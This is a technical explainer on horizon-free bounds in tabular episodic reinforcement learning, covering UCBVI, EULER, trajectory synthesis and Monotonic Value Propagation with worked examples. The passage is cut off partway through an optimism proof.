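# Horizon-free bounds in reinforcement learning: how the number of episodes needed to learn depends on their length

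## What does it mean for a learning guarantee not to depend on episode length?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent learns to act well by trial and error. In episodic reinforcement learning, the agent repeats the same task in attempts called episodes, each with a fixed number of steps. At every step the agent observes a state, takes an action and collects some reward, often zero. Theorists call the number of steps in an episode the horizon and write it as H. If a robot gets 1,000 motor commands to cross a room, its horizon is 1,000.

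A horizon-free guarantee is a theorem that bounds the number of episodes an agent needs to learn by a quantity that does not depend on the episode length H, or depends on it only through a logarithm. One would expect an agent to need more episodes as H grows, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it and the reward for a good decision may arrive thousands of steps later. Theorists proved a series of horizon-free theorems between 2020 and 2026. What these theorems mean depends heavily on definitions, above all on what one counts and how one scales the reward.

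### A corridor with a prize at the end

The standard model of an episodic task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has S states, A actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), a horizon H and a distribution for the first state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The model is tabular if S and A are small enough for the learner to keep a separate estimate for every state-action pair.

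A simple example is a corridor of three rooms with a prize room at the end. Each of the three rooms has a red door and a blue door. The correct door lets the agent into the next room with probability 0.8; otherwise it jams and the agent stays put. The wrong door leads back to the first room. The agent isn't told which colour is correct, and the answer may differ from room to room. In the prize room, any action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent outside, where nothing more happens until the episode's H steps run out. There are five states and two actions, so SA = 10.

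A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it may look at the step number as well as the state. The value function Vₕ(s; π) is the reward that policy π still expects to collect from state s at step h. The best achievable value, V⋆ₕ(s), obeys the Bellman equations, which work backwards from the end of the episode:

Q⋆ₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V⋆ₕ₊₁(s′), summed over next states s′

V⋆ₕ(s) = the largest Q⋆ₕ(s, a) over all actions a

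Every value is zero after the last step. The same recursion holds for a fixed policy, with that policy's action in place of the best action.

In the corridor with one step left, the prize room is worth 1 and every other state 0. With two steps left, the third room is worth 0.8. With three left, the third room is worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 and the second room 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With four left, the first room is worth 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.512. So the best policy earns 0.512 on average if H = 4, about 0.82 if H = 5, and more than 0.999 if H = 10. Having more steps left never lowers a state's value, because rewards are never negative and the agent can always act as if it had fewer steps.

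The best policy in the corridor is stationary, meaning that it chooses a door based only on the current room. In many other problems, the best action also depends on how many steps remain. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) gives an example with two states. In the first state, one action gives a reward of 1/H and stays there, while the other gives a reward of 1 and moves to a second state that has no rewards and no way out. The best plan is to take the first action for H − 1 steps and the second action on the last step, for a total of 2 − 1/H. A deterministic stationary policy must always take the same action in the first state, so it gets only 1. Although the transitions and rewards are the same at every step, the best action and the value of a state change over the episode, which causes much of the technical difficulty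 later on.

### Regret, sample complexity and the performance gap

There are three common ways to score a learner. Regret adds up what the agent loses while it is learning. If the agent plays policy πₖ in episode k, starting from state s₁ᵏ, then over K episodes

Regret(K) = Σₖ [ V⋆₁(s₁ᵏ) − V₁(s₁ᵏ; πₖ) ].

If an agent in the corridor with H = 5 spends twenty episodes on policies that never reach the prize and then plays perfectly, its regret rises to about 16.4 and then stops growing.

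PAC ("probably approximately correct") sample complexity is the number of episodes an algorithm needs before it can output a policy whose value is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. It doesn't count reward lost during learning. Both measures assume that the agent chooses its own actions. When it must instead learn from a fixed dataset recorded by someone else, the natural score is the performance gap, which is the value of some comparison policy minus the value of the learned policy.

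A regret bound easily yields a PAC bound. The standard method, which later papers credit to Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, is to run the algorithm for K episodes and then pick one of the K policies it played, uniformly at random. On average, the chosen policy falls short of the optimum by Regret(K)/K. Since this shortfall is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that it is at most 3 Regret(K)/K with probability at least 2/3. If the regret is at most C√K, then 9C²/ε² episodes are enough to bring it down to ε with that probability. The argument needs a fixed distribution for the starting state, whereas regret bounds often let an adversary pick the state. *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (2019) works through the argument for one algorithm. *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning*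 (2024) describes the usual way to raise the 2/3 probability, which is to repeat the whole experiment about 3 log(1/δ) times, test the resulting policies and keep the best.

Most regret bounds have the form √(SAK) + B, ignoring logarithmic factors. The part that grows with K is the leading term, and B is the burn-in term. Dividing by K, setting the result equal to ε and solving for K gives a PAC bound of order SA/ε² + B/ε episodes, so a large burn-in term matters most when ε is large and a rough answer is enough.

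Converting a PAC guarantee into a regret bound is lossy, because the PAC guarantee covers only the final policy. One method is to explore until an ε-optimal policy is found and then play it for the remaining episodes. Ignoring the dependence on S and A, with K = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, exploration takes about 10,000 episodes that may each lose as much as 1, and the remaining 990,000 lose up to 0.01 each. The total is near 20,000, while a √K regret bound would give about 1,000. Even the best choice of ε gives regret of order K^(2/3), and Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, proved that a PAC bound of order 1/ε² alone cannot guarantee a better rate. If ε stays fixed while K grows, regret can be linear in K, because many PAC algorithms stop learning once they have an ε-optimal policy and may then lose ε/2 in every later episode.

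The horizon-free papers use "PAC" for a guarantee about the single policy the algorithm returns at the end. Dann and colleagues use it for a bound on the total number of episodes, over an endless run, in which the agent plays a policy more than ε worse than optimal. Even the first conversion fails under this stricter definition, because an algorithm with excellent regret may keep making rare bad mistakes indefinitely.

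### Why the unit is an episode and the maximum is 1

A guarantee that counts steps instead of episodes must depend on episode length, because, as Li and colleagues note, any algorithm needs at least on the order of H observed transitions to find a near-optimal policy. For example, if one door in the corridor opens with probability only 1/H per try, it opens at least once in H tries about 63% of the time, so it matters a great deal to the return. The agent needs H tries on average to see the door open once, but H tries fit into a single episode.

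A longer episode makes the problem longer but also provides more data, and the open question was whether the extra data makes up for the extra length. Li and colleagues keep the same unit even when the learner has a simulator and can sample any state-action pair at will, counting queries in batches of H. An episode counts in full even if the agent gives up halfway through. This convention is fair, but it means a horizon-free theorem doesn't save wall-clock time, since a million-step episode still takes a million steps to play.

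Rewards also have to be scaled carefully. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, returns can reach H, and an error of 0.1 is a far stricter demand when H is a million than when H is ten. It makes more sense to aim for an error of ε times the largest possible return, so theorists divide rewards by that maximum and assume that returns are at most 1. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2022) notes that this loses no generality, because a different maximum only rescales the regret.

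Most older papers use other units, so their bounds are misleading unless they are converted. Jin and colleagues, for instance, allow a reward of up to 1 per step and count total steps, T = KH. Their regret bound of √(H³SAT) equals H²√(SAK) in terms of episodes, and dividing by the maximum return of H gives H√(SAK).

### Two ways to cap the reward

There are two ways to keep the return at or below 1. The stricter one limits every reward to 1/H. The other, bounded total reward, requires only that rewards be non-negative and add up to at most 1 in every possible episode. Jiang and Agarwal (2018) argued for capping only the sum in *Open Problem*, a short note for the learning-theory conference COLT.

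The corridor's whole reward arrives in one step, so it satisfies the cap on total reward but violates the per-step cap of 1/H whenever H exceeds 1. Shrinking the reward to 1/H makes the corridor comply, but the best possible return also becomes 1/H, and an error of ε becomes ε/H. A bound of SA/ε² episodes under the stricter cap therefore becomes SAH²/ε² for the original accuracy. With SA = 10, ε = 0.1 and H = 1,000, this raises the number of episodes from 1,000 to a billion.

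Under the 1/H cap, no single step can matter much, so an agent that makes mistakes for ten steps and then recovers its position has lost at most 10/H. If only the total reward is bounded, a single step can carry all of an episode's reward. This weaker assumption covers every problem the cap does, as well as the sparse and spiky rewards that people tend to have in mind when they call a long task hard. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020) add in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* that proofs under it are harder, because one has to analyze the episode as a whole.

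### Dynamics that stay put, and a model class that contains the truth

The corridor's doors behave the same way at step 3 as at step 300. An MDP with this property is time-homogeneous. Without this property, the learner faces a separate transition table for each of the H steps, and an episode supplies only one observation per table. The extra data in a longer episode then doesn't help, because it concerns only the additional tables. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, note that a factor of about √H in the regret is unavoidable in general in this setting. Jin and colleagues let the dynamics change at every step, which accounts for part of the H in their bound. Horizon-free results for tabular problems assume time-homogeneous dynamics, but policies and values can still vary from step to step, as the two-state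 example showed.

Realizability is the assumption that the class of candidates the learner searches contains the true dynamics or, for a learner that copies an expert, the expert's policy. It holds automatically in a tabular problem, where the class contains every possible transition table, but becomes a real restriction when there are too many states to tabulate. Suppose a learner in the corridor considered only models in which doors never jam. It would never learn the true probability of 0.8, however much data it had, and its estimates of how long the walk takes would stay wrong.

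### The one-step benchmark

The natural baseline for judging whether long problems are harder is H = 1. The agent sees a state, picks an action, collects a reward, and the episode ends. This is the contextual bandit problem, where the state is the "context" and the actions are the arms of a slot machine. Nothing the agent does affects what it sees next.

The difficulty of a contextual bandit is well understood. Suppose first that there is a single context with A arms, one of which is better than the rest by a margin Δ. Finding that arm takes on the order of A/Δ² pulls. If Δ is about √(A/n), a learner with n pulls cannot reliably find the best arm in time, and it loses about Δ per pull, for a total of order √(nA). Now suppose that S unrelated contexts share K rounds equally. The learner loses on the order of √(KA/S) in each context's K/S rounds, for a total of order √(SAK). Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi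 (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, run a separate bandit algorithm for each context and get an upper bound of √(2SAK ln A), so √(SAK) is the right order up to a logarithmic factor. In PAC terms, this is on the order of SA/ε² episodes.

The same lower bound applies to every longer horizon, because any contextual bandit problem can be padded to H steps. The agent makes its one decision at the first step, then moves to a dead state that gives no reward for the remaining H − 1 steps. The result is a time-homogeneous MDP with one extra state and a total reward of at most 1. An algorithm with lower regret on all such MDPs would also beat the bandit lower bound, which is impossible, so no horizon-free theorem can improve on √(SAK) in the worst case.

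### What different dependences on H cost

For the corridor's SA = 10 and an accuracy of ε = 0.1, the bandit benchmark SA/ε² is 1,000 episodes. Without constants and burn-in terms, various bounds give roughly the following numbers of episodes.

| Form of the bound | H = 10 | H = 1,000 | H = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial: SAH²/ε² | 100,000 | 1 billion | 1,000 trillion |
| Polynomial: SAH/ε² | 10,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
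| Logarithmic: SA(ln H)³/ε² | 12,000 | 330,000 | 2.6 million |
| Logarithmic: SA ln H/ε² | 2,300 | 6,900 | 13,800 |
| No dependence: SA/ε² | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Logarithmic bounds are called nearly horizon-free, and those in the last row are completely horizon-free. The power of the logarithm still matters, because at H = 10 a bound with a cubed logarithm is worse than the linear bound. With a single logarithm, though, increasing the episode length from ten steps to a million multiplies the bound by only six, so it is fair to ask why anyone would remove it.

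Removing the logarithm matters mostly in principle. Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider episodes of length H = 2ᴷ, where K is the number of episodes. Then log H is proportional to K, so a regret bound of order √(K log H) grows linearly in K and no longer shows that the agent learns anything. This would happen with forty episodes of about a trillion steps each. Few people will ever run that experiment, but a bound that contains log H leaves open whether the horizon matters at all.

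### The question of 2018

In 2018, researchers regarded long horizons as hard, but the sample complexity in the best published theorems depended on the horizon H only "at a superficial level", as Jiang and Agarwal put it. They suspected that the theorems' technical assumptions had hidden the difficulty, and asked whether one could prove a lower bound that grows with H without those assumptions.

The cap of 1/H on each reward was one possible problem with these bounds. Another was the range in which they applied. An algorithm of that period might have a regret bound with a leading term of √(SAK), which doesn't contain H, and a burn-in term of S²AH, which does but which people tend to overlook. For a five-state, two-action problem such as the corridor with H = 1,000,000, the burn-in term is 50 million. Regret can never exceed K when returns are at most 1, so the bound is uninformative until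 the agent has played more than 50 million episodes. Zhang and colleagues (2020), summarising the argument, write that such bounds become informative only when K is much larger than H, whereas in applications with long horizons, such as control, the interesting case has far fewer episodes than steps per episode.

Under the choices above, the dynamics are time-homogeneous and unknown, the total reward is at most 1, and the starting state comes from a fixed distribution. The question is then how many episodes it takes to find an ε-optimal policy. Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number must grow polynomially with H even when S and A are constants, but a 2020 theorem refuted this. Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the conjectured lower bounds as SAH/ε² episodes, or √(SAHK) in regret, which is the second row of the table. These bounds would have made learning over long episodes provably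 harder than the one-step problem, by a factor of H in episodes.

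## Why did earlier guarantees grow with episode length, and was that growth necessary?

The conjecture that long episodes require more data is based on a simple calculation. A learner that estimates transition probabilities from data gets each of them slightly wrong, and these errors can have an effect at every step of an H-step episode. If the effects are all in the same direction, their total grows in proportion to H.

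### How small errors add up

Suppose a learner has an estimate P̂ of the true dynamics P and knows the rewards. It evaluates the same policy in both models, getting the true value V and the estimated value V̂. The Bellman recursion holds in each model, and the rewards cancel when one recursion is subtracted from the other. If the policy takes action a in state s at step h, then

Vₕ(s) − V̂ₕ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′) − Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V̂ₕ₊₁(s′).

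Adding and subtracting Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′) splits the right-hand side in two:

Vₕ(s) − V̂ₕ(s) = Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)] Vₕ₊₁(s′) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) [Vₕ₊₁(s′) − V̂ₕ₊₁(s′)].

The first sum is the one-step error from using the wrong probabilities once and the true values from then on. The second sum is the original difference one step later, averaged over the estimated model. We can split it in the same way, and repeat this until the end of the episode, where every value is zero. So the total error V₁ − V̂₁ equals the expected sum of the one-step errors along an episode played in the estimated model.

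Now suppose that P̂ misplaces at most a share η of the probability for every state and action. Values lie between 0 and 1, so each one-step error is at most η. The last step has no future value to misjudge, so the total error is at most (H − 1)η. This result is the simulation lemma. According to *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024), Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002 to work out how accurately a learner can evaluate a policy after visiting each state and action a given number of times. A learner that picks the best policy in its estimated model loses at most twice as much, because it may overestimate the value of its own choice and underestimate the value of the true optimum.

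Take the corridor with H = 4, and suppose the learner believes that correct doors open with probability 0.79 instead of 0.8, so that η = 0.01. The best policy is worth 0.8³ = 0.512, as before, and the learner's estimate is 0.79³ ≈ 0.493. The one-step errors account for the difference exactly:

- Getting through the first door at once raises the agent's prospects from 0 to 0.64, so the first error is 0.01 × 0.64 = 0.0064.
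- The agent reaches the second room on time with estimated probability 0.79, and getting through that door is worth 0.8, which adds about 0.0063.
- The third door adds 0.79² × 0.01 × 1, or about 0.0062.

The sum is 0.019, below the lemma's upper bound of 0.03. If H = 10, the bound rises to 0.09, but the actual error falls to about 0.0001 because the agent has time to retry a jammed door.

Some problems come close to the ceiling's linear growth. One is a version of the prize room that pays 1/H at every step. The agent starts there and can never leave, but the learner's model wrongly gives it a 0.001 chance per step of falling outside. The true value is 1 for every H, while the estimate is too low by 0.0045 if H = 10, by 0.048 if H = 100 and by 0.37 if H = 1,000. Lobel and Parr use a similar two-state example to show that their own, sharper version of the lemma cannot be improved. They point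 out that the usual recursion overcounts because it adds another η of misplaced probability at every step, even when there is none left to misplace. After t steps the true and learned models still agree on at least (1 − η)ᵗ of the probability, so the error levels off. The growth is linear, however, as long as ηH is small.

In *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Jiang, who posed the 2018 problem with Agarwal, calls linear accumulation of error the best one can hope for in general. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements must come from the objective the learner optimizes, because a tighter analysis of the simulation gap won't provide them. Both remarks concern arbitrary errors in a model. Errors that come from averaging random observations have more structure,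 which the later theorems use.

### What the errors cost in episodes

A learner that has tried an action in a state n times can estimate the action's average future value there by averaging the values of the n next states it saw. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average of n independent draws between 0 and 1 is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. The error is therefore of order 1/√n.

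Suppose K episodes spread their KH steps evenly over the SA state-action pairs, so that each pair is observed n = KH/(SA) times. Adding up H errors of size 1/√n gives a total error of √(SAH/K), and setting this equal to ε gives K = SAH/ε². K grows with H because the extra observations from longer episodes shrink each error by a factor of √H, but there are H times as many errors to add. Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that this many episodes are necessary.

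The calculation assumes that the learner needs only one average per pair. Estimating the whole distribution over S next states accurately would take about S times as much data. In the lecture *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, Jamieson explains how to avoid this when the learner has a simulator. To find one good policy, it is enough to estimate the average of the optimal value function V⋆, which is a single number per pair because V⋆ is fixed. Jamieson also warns that Hoeffding's inequality would not apply to the value of the learned policy, because that value depends on the same samples. The same difficulty arises below, when the learner has to explore.

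### The variances along an episode add up to at most 1/4

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the future value, so it allows for every step being a coin toss between a future worth 0 and a future worth 1. That cannot happen at every step of an episode whose total return is at most 1.

To see why, fix a policy and a starting state, and suppose the rewards are deterministic. Let Dₕ be the amount by which the value of the next state differs from what the agent could expect before seeing it:

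Dₕ = Vₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁) − Σ P(s′ | sₕ, aₕ) Vₕ₊₁(s′).

By the Bellman equation, the sum on the right equals Vₕ(sₕ) − r(sₕ, aₕ), so Dₕ = r(sₕ, aₕ) + Vₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁) − Vₕ(sₕ). When these terms are added over the whole episode, the intermediate values cancel:

D₁ + D₂ + … + D_H = return − V₁(s₁).

Each Dₕ has mean zero given everything that happened before it, so the different Dₕ are uncorrelated and their variances add. This gives the total-variance identity:

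Var(return) = expected sum over h of the variance of Vₕ₊₁(s′), with s′ drawn from P(· | sₕ, aₕ).

A return G between 0 and 1 satisfies G² ≤ G. If its mean is m, its variance is at most m − m², which is never more than 1/4. So the expected one-step variances total at most 1/4, however many steps the episode has.

In the corridor with H = 4, the best policy earns 1 with probability 0.512 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.512 × 0.488 ≈ 0.250. The first door contributes 0.16 × 0.64² ≈ 0.066. The second contributes 0.16 × 0.8² with probability 0.8, or about 0.082, and the third contributes 0.16 with probability 0.64, or about 0.102. The three contributions also add up to 0.250. With H = 10, the agent almost always reaches the prize, and the nine attempts together have a variance of only about 0.0003.

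Bernstein's inequality turns this fact into a better bound. If the future value has variance v, the error after n visits is of order √(v/n), plus a smaller term of order 1/n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Σ √(v/n) ≤ √(Σ v) × √(Σ 1/n),

where the sums run over every step of every episode. The identity limits the first sum to about K/4. In the second sum, each state-action pair contributes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows like a logarithm, so all SA pairs together contribute about SA ln(KH). The total error over K episodes is then of order √(SAK ln(KH)). With Hoeffding's inequality, the same calculation would have given √(SAHK).

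### UCBVI and EULER

*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) applies this argument in an algorithm called UCBVI ("upper confidence bound value iteration"). Before each episode, UCBVI estimates the transition probabilities from all the transitions observed so far. It then computes values by working backwards through the Bellman equations, adding to each state-action pair a bonus that shrinks as visits accumulate. With high probability, these values are at least as high as the true optimal values. This approach, known as optimism, makes the agent explore. If a rarely tried action looks good only because of its bonus, the agent tries it and the bonus shrinks.

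UCBVI has two kinds of bonus. The simpler one uses only the range of the values and is proportional to 1/√n. The other uses the variance of the estimated next-state values. Because the learner's estimated values may vary less than the true optimal ones, this bonus needs an extra term to keep the plan optimistic.

Azar and colleagues allow rewards of up to 1 per step. After division by H, so that each reward is at most 1/H, their regret bound for the simple bonus has a leading term of order √(SAHK), just as the calculation with Hoeffding's inequality suggests. With the variance-based bonus, the bound becomes

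Regret(K) ≤ 30L√(SAK) + 2500S²AHL² + 4√(HKL),

where L = ln(5HSAT/δ) and T = KH is the total number of steps. The first term contains H only inside the logarithm. It dominates the bound if SA ≥ H and K is at least of order H²S³A.

This works only for uniformly small rewards. Under bounded total reward, the guarantee weakens to SAH²/ε² episodes. Zanette and Brunskill (2019), in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge*, removed this restriction with an algorithm called EULER. It maintains an upper and a lower estimate of the optimal value function and uses the gap between them to set the extra allowance in the bonus. If no episode can return more than G, its regret is of order

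G√(SAK) + S²AH² + S^1.5·A·H^2.5,

ignoring logarithms. Under bounded total reward, G is at most 1 and the leading term is √(SAK), the same as for a contextual bandit. EULER doesn't need to be told G.

Zanette and Brunskill also prove a version in which the leading term depends on the largest one-step variance, which can be far below the worst case. In a deterministic problem that variance is zero, and the √K term disappears. An agent that knows the dynamics are deterministic needs to try each transition only once, which takes on the order of SA episodes, so horizon dependence is a problem only when long episodes are combined with randomness.

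### Why the burn-in terms remained

The burn-in terms come from the dependence that Jamieson warns about. UCBVI plans with optimistic values that it computes from the same data as P̂, so Bernstein's inequality doesn't apply to them directly. Azar and colleagues therefore split the error into the error in averaging the fixed function V⋆ and a correction for the difference between V⋆ and the optimistic values.

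The correction is a product of two errors, so it shrinks quickly as data come in, but it recurs at every step. Azar and colleagues control it by letting each step inflate the error of the next by a factor of 1 + 1/H, so that over H steps the error grows by a factor of at most e ≈ 2.7. This per-step limit holds only for next states that the agent has seen often enough. The remainder is of order SH/n at a state-action pair's nth visit, and summing it over all visits to all pairs gives S²AH times logarithms.

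Azar and colleagues expected that a more careful analysis would save a factor of H in the burn-in term and √H in the third term. If returns are scaled to be at most 1, those savings would remove H from the entire bound, apart from logarithms. They did not prove this, and the result would have covered only uniformly small rewards. In *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) corrected several slips in the proof and cut the lower-order constants by a factor of about 4, but the burn-in term kept its order. Their smaller bonus still roughly halved the regret on RiverSwim, a standard test in which the agent swims against a current, with five states and H = 10. They credit Monotonic Value Propagation, an algorithm that came after UCBVI, with removing the requirement of a large K.

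Regret never exceeds K, so neither bound is informative when there are fewer episodes than steps per episode (K < H). In that case, UCBVI's burn-in term and its √(HK) term each exceed K. With constants and logarithms included, UCBVI's bound for five states, two actions, H = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 drops below K only after nearly 300 billion episodes. EULER's burn-in term for the same problem is about 750 million episodes, before constants and logarithms.

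The PAC form of the bound has the same limitation. The term SA/ε² is larger than S²AH/ε only if ε is below 1/(SH), which is 1/5,000 in this example. At an accuracy of 0.1, the burn-in term determines the bound, and it grows at least linearly with H. So as of 2019, it was still possible that learning a roughly good policy required more episodes when the episodes were longer.

### Evaluating whole policies instead

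Nearly all of these algorithms learn the optimal value function by working backwards one step at a time. In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) regarded this as the main barrier and used a different approach, which they call trajectory synthesis.

An agent can evaluate a single policy by playing it repeatedly and averaging the returns. Each return is between 0 and 1, so about 1/ε² episodes are enough to estimate the policy's expected return to within ε, however long the episodes are. If there are N candidate policies, making all N averages this accurate at once takes about ln N/ε² returns per policy. An algorithm could therefore find a good policy if it had a suitable list of candidates and didn't have to play each one in the real environment.

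Wang and colleagues build their list of candidate policies from a list of models. They round every transition probability and reward to a multiple of a small number g, which leaves at most (1/g + 1)^(S²A + SA) possible models, and take one optimal policy from each. They don't list every policy because a policy may choose a different action at each step, so there are A^(SH) deterministic policies, and the logarithm of that number grows linearly with H.

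Every possible true MDP is close to some model on this grid. By the simulation lemma, the optimal policy of that model is within 8HSg of the true optimum, which is ε/4 when g = ε/(32HS). The lemma's factor of H has little effect here because it only makes the grid finer, and the logarithm of the number of models grows like S²A ln(HS/ε).

For the corridor with ε = 0.1 and H = 1,000, the list has up to about 10³⁷² policies, a number whose natural logarithm is about 860. Raising H to a million increases that logarithm to about 1,270. For the set of all deterministic policies, the same change would increase the logarithm from about 3,500 to 3.5 million. The argument depends on time-homogeneous dynamics. If each step had its own transition table, the exponent in the list's size would contain another factor of H and the advantage would disappear.

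The agent cannot play 10³⁷² policies, so it reuses its data to simulate them. For every state-action pair, it keeps a list of the next states and rewards it has observed, in order. To simulate a policy, it starts in the first state, looks up the policy's action, takes the first unused entry from the list for that pair and moves to the next state recorded there. It repeats this for H steps. Because the dynamics are time-homogeneous, an observation from one step can be used at any other. If no list runs out, the simulated episode has the same distribution as a real one.

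Suppose the correct doors in the corridor are red, red and blue, and the agent has played only "always red". It has plenty of data on the red doors in all three rooms. A simulation of "red, red, blue" fails in the third room because the list for that room's blue door is empty.

Such failures do little harm if they are rare. Wang and colleagues run many independent copies of the simulator and count how often each policy's simulation fails. If at most a fraction 3ε/16 of the copies fail, the algorithm gives the failed episodes a return of zero and accepts the average return, which is then off by at most 3ε/16 because returns never exceed 1. If more fail, the agent plays the policy in the real environment and adds it to a list of played policies. It also discards all stored transitions and replays every policy on the list to collect new ones, to keep the samples independent.

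**This happens rarely.** For each state-action pair, let μ be the largest number such that some policy played so far visits the pair at least μ times in one episode with probability at least ε/(16SA). The agent repeats each policy often enough that the stored data contain several times μ observations of the pair. A new policy can therefore fail often only if it visits some pair at least twice as many times as any earlier policy did, or visits a pair that no earlier policy reached with that probability. Playing the new policy then at least doubles μ for that pair, or raises it from 0 to 1.

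No policy can visit a pair more than H times in an episode, so μ can rise at most log₂H + 1 times per pair. With the corridor's ten pairs, at most 100 policies need to be played if H = 1,000, and at most 200 if H = 1,000,000. All the others on the enormous list can be evaluated from stored data.

### The bound and its price

Putting these pieces together, Wang and colleagues proved that the algorithm returns an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ after a number of episodes of order

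(S³A³ (log H)² / ε³) × log(SA/ε) × [S²A log(HS/ε) + log(1/δ)].

H appears only in logarithms, so at any fixed accuracy the bound refutes the conjecture.

The table gives the four bounds as the number of episodes needed for accuracy ε when the return is at most 1. It omits constants and all logarithms except the powers of log H in the last row.

| Algorithm | Assumption on rewards | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
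| UCBVI, simple bonus (2017) | each at most 1/H | SAH/ε² + S²AH/ε |
| UCBVI, variance-based bonus (2017) | each at most 1/H | (SA + H)/ε² + S²AH/ε |
| EULER (2019) | total at most 1 | SA/ε² + (S²AH² + S^1.5·A·H^2.5)/ε |
| Trajectory synthesis (2020) | total at most 1 | S⁵A⁴(log H)³/ε³ |

The new bound is much worse in S, A and ε. For the corridor with H = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, it is about 120 billion episodes, compared with 7.6 billion for EULER. With H = 1,000,000, it rises to about 800 billion, while EULER's rises to more than 200,000 trillion. The algorithm is also too slow to run, even on the corridor, because it has to simulate every policy on a list whose length is exponential in the numbers of states and actions.

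All three reviewers of the version of *Is Long Horizon RL More Difficult Than Short Horizon RL?* (2020) published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, commented on the algorithm's running time. One also asked why the algorithm throws its data away. The authors replied that their proof relies on independent samples and that they did not know whether the algorithm would still be correct if it kept the data.

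The third reviewer raised the sharpest objection, that the paper "overclaims". The reviewer argued that the result improves on EULER only when 1/ε is smaller than H and is worse when ε is very small, so it settles the conjecture less definitively than a quick reading suggests. The authors agreed about very small ε and promised to say so in the introduction. But they pointed out that Jiang and Agarwal had asked about a polynomial lower bound and named ε much larger than 1/H as the relevant range. The reviewer accepted this and called the work a helpful contribution.

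The paper's case is stronger than the reviewer's, although the reviewer was right that the picture was incomplete. The reviewer's comparison used a burn-in term proportional to H for EULER, but the published term grows like H^2.5, so the new result compares more favorably than the review suggested. Ignoring factors of S, A and logarithms, trajectory synthesis needs fewer than the conjectured H/ε² episodes whenever ε is above 1/H, and EULER does so whenever ε is below 1/H^1.5. Between those two values, neither theorem ruled out the conjectured rate.

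Wang and colleagues conjectured that the number of episodes needed is SA/ε² times a power of log H, so the weak dependence on H would not require a worse dependence on S, A or ε. They left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm could achieve logarithmic dependence on H, and in particular whether an optimistic algorithm similar to UCBVI could.

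## How does an efficient algorithm reduce the dependence to a logarithm?

Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that an optimistic algorithm can achieve a logarithmic dependence on H in polynomial time. Their algorithm, Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP), is similar to UCBVI but has a simpler bonus and a proof that adds up the errors differently.

### The algorithm

MVP counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state, N(s, a), and how often each next state followed, N(s, a, s′). When some N(s, a) reaches a power of two, MVP sets P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′)/N(s, a), records the current count as n(s, a) and computes a new policy at the end of the episode. The estimates and the policy stay the same until the next time a count doubles.

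Planning starts from V_{H+1} = 0 and works backwards through h = H, H − 1, …, 1:

Qₕ(s, a) = min{ r̂(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′) + bₕ(s, a), 1 }

Vₕ(s) = the largest Qₕ(s, a) over all actions a

At step h, the agent takes the action with the largest Qₕ. The bonus has three parts:

bₕ(s, a) = c₁√(v̂ι/n) + c₂√(r̂ι/n) + c₃ι/n

Here v̂ is the variance of Vₕ₊₁(s′) when s′ follows P̂(· | s, a), and ι = ln(2/δ). The first part allows for errors in the transition probabilities and the second for errors in the reward. The second uses r̂ in place of a variance because a reward between 0 and 1 has a variance no larger than its mean. The third part covers the error that the other two miss when n is small. The constants are c₁ = 460/9 ≈ 51, c₂ = 2√2 ≈ 2.8 and c₃ = 544/9 ≈ 60.

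The reward estimate r̂ is the average over the latest half of the visits. If MVP averaged over all visits, an early reward would count in every later estimate, and its total weight in the proof would grow like the logarithm of the number of visits. Because MVP uses only the latest half, each reward's total weight is at most 2.

The algorithm rarely replans. In the corridor with H = 1,000 and K = 1,000,000, no count can exceed a billion, and there are 30 powers of two up to a billion. Each of the ten state-action pairs can therefore trigger at most 30 new plans, so there are at most 300 in a million episodes, whereas UCBVI makes a new plan for every episode. Each plan takes about S²AH = 50,000 multiplications.

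### Why older bonuses required an accuracy of ε/H

The usual proof that a plan is optimistic works by induction from the last step. If Vₕ₊₁ ≥ V⋆ₕ₊₁ already holds, then

r̂ + Σ P̂ Vₕ₊₁ + bₕ ≥ r̂ + Σ P̂ V⋆ₕ₊₁ + bₕ,

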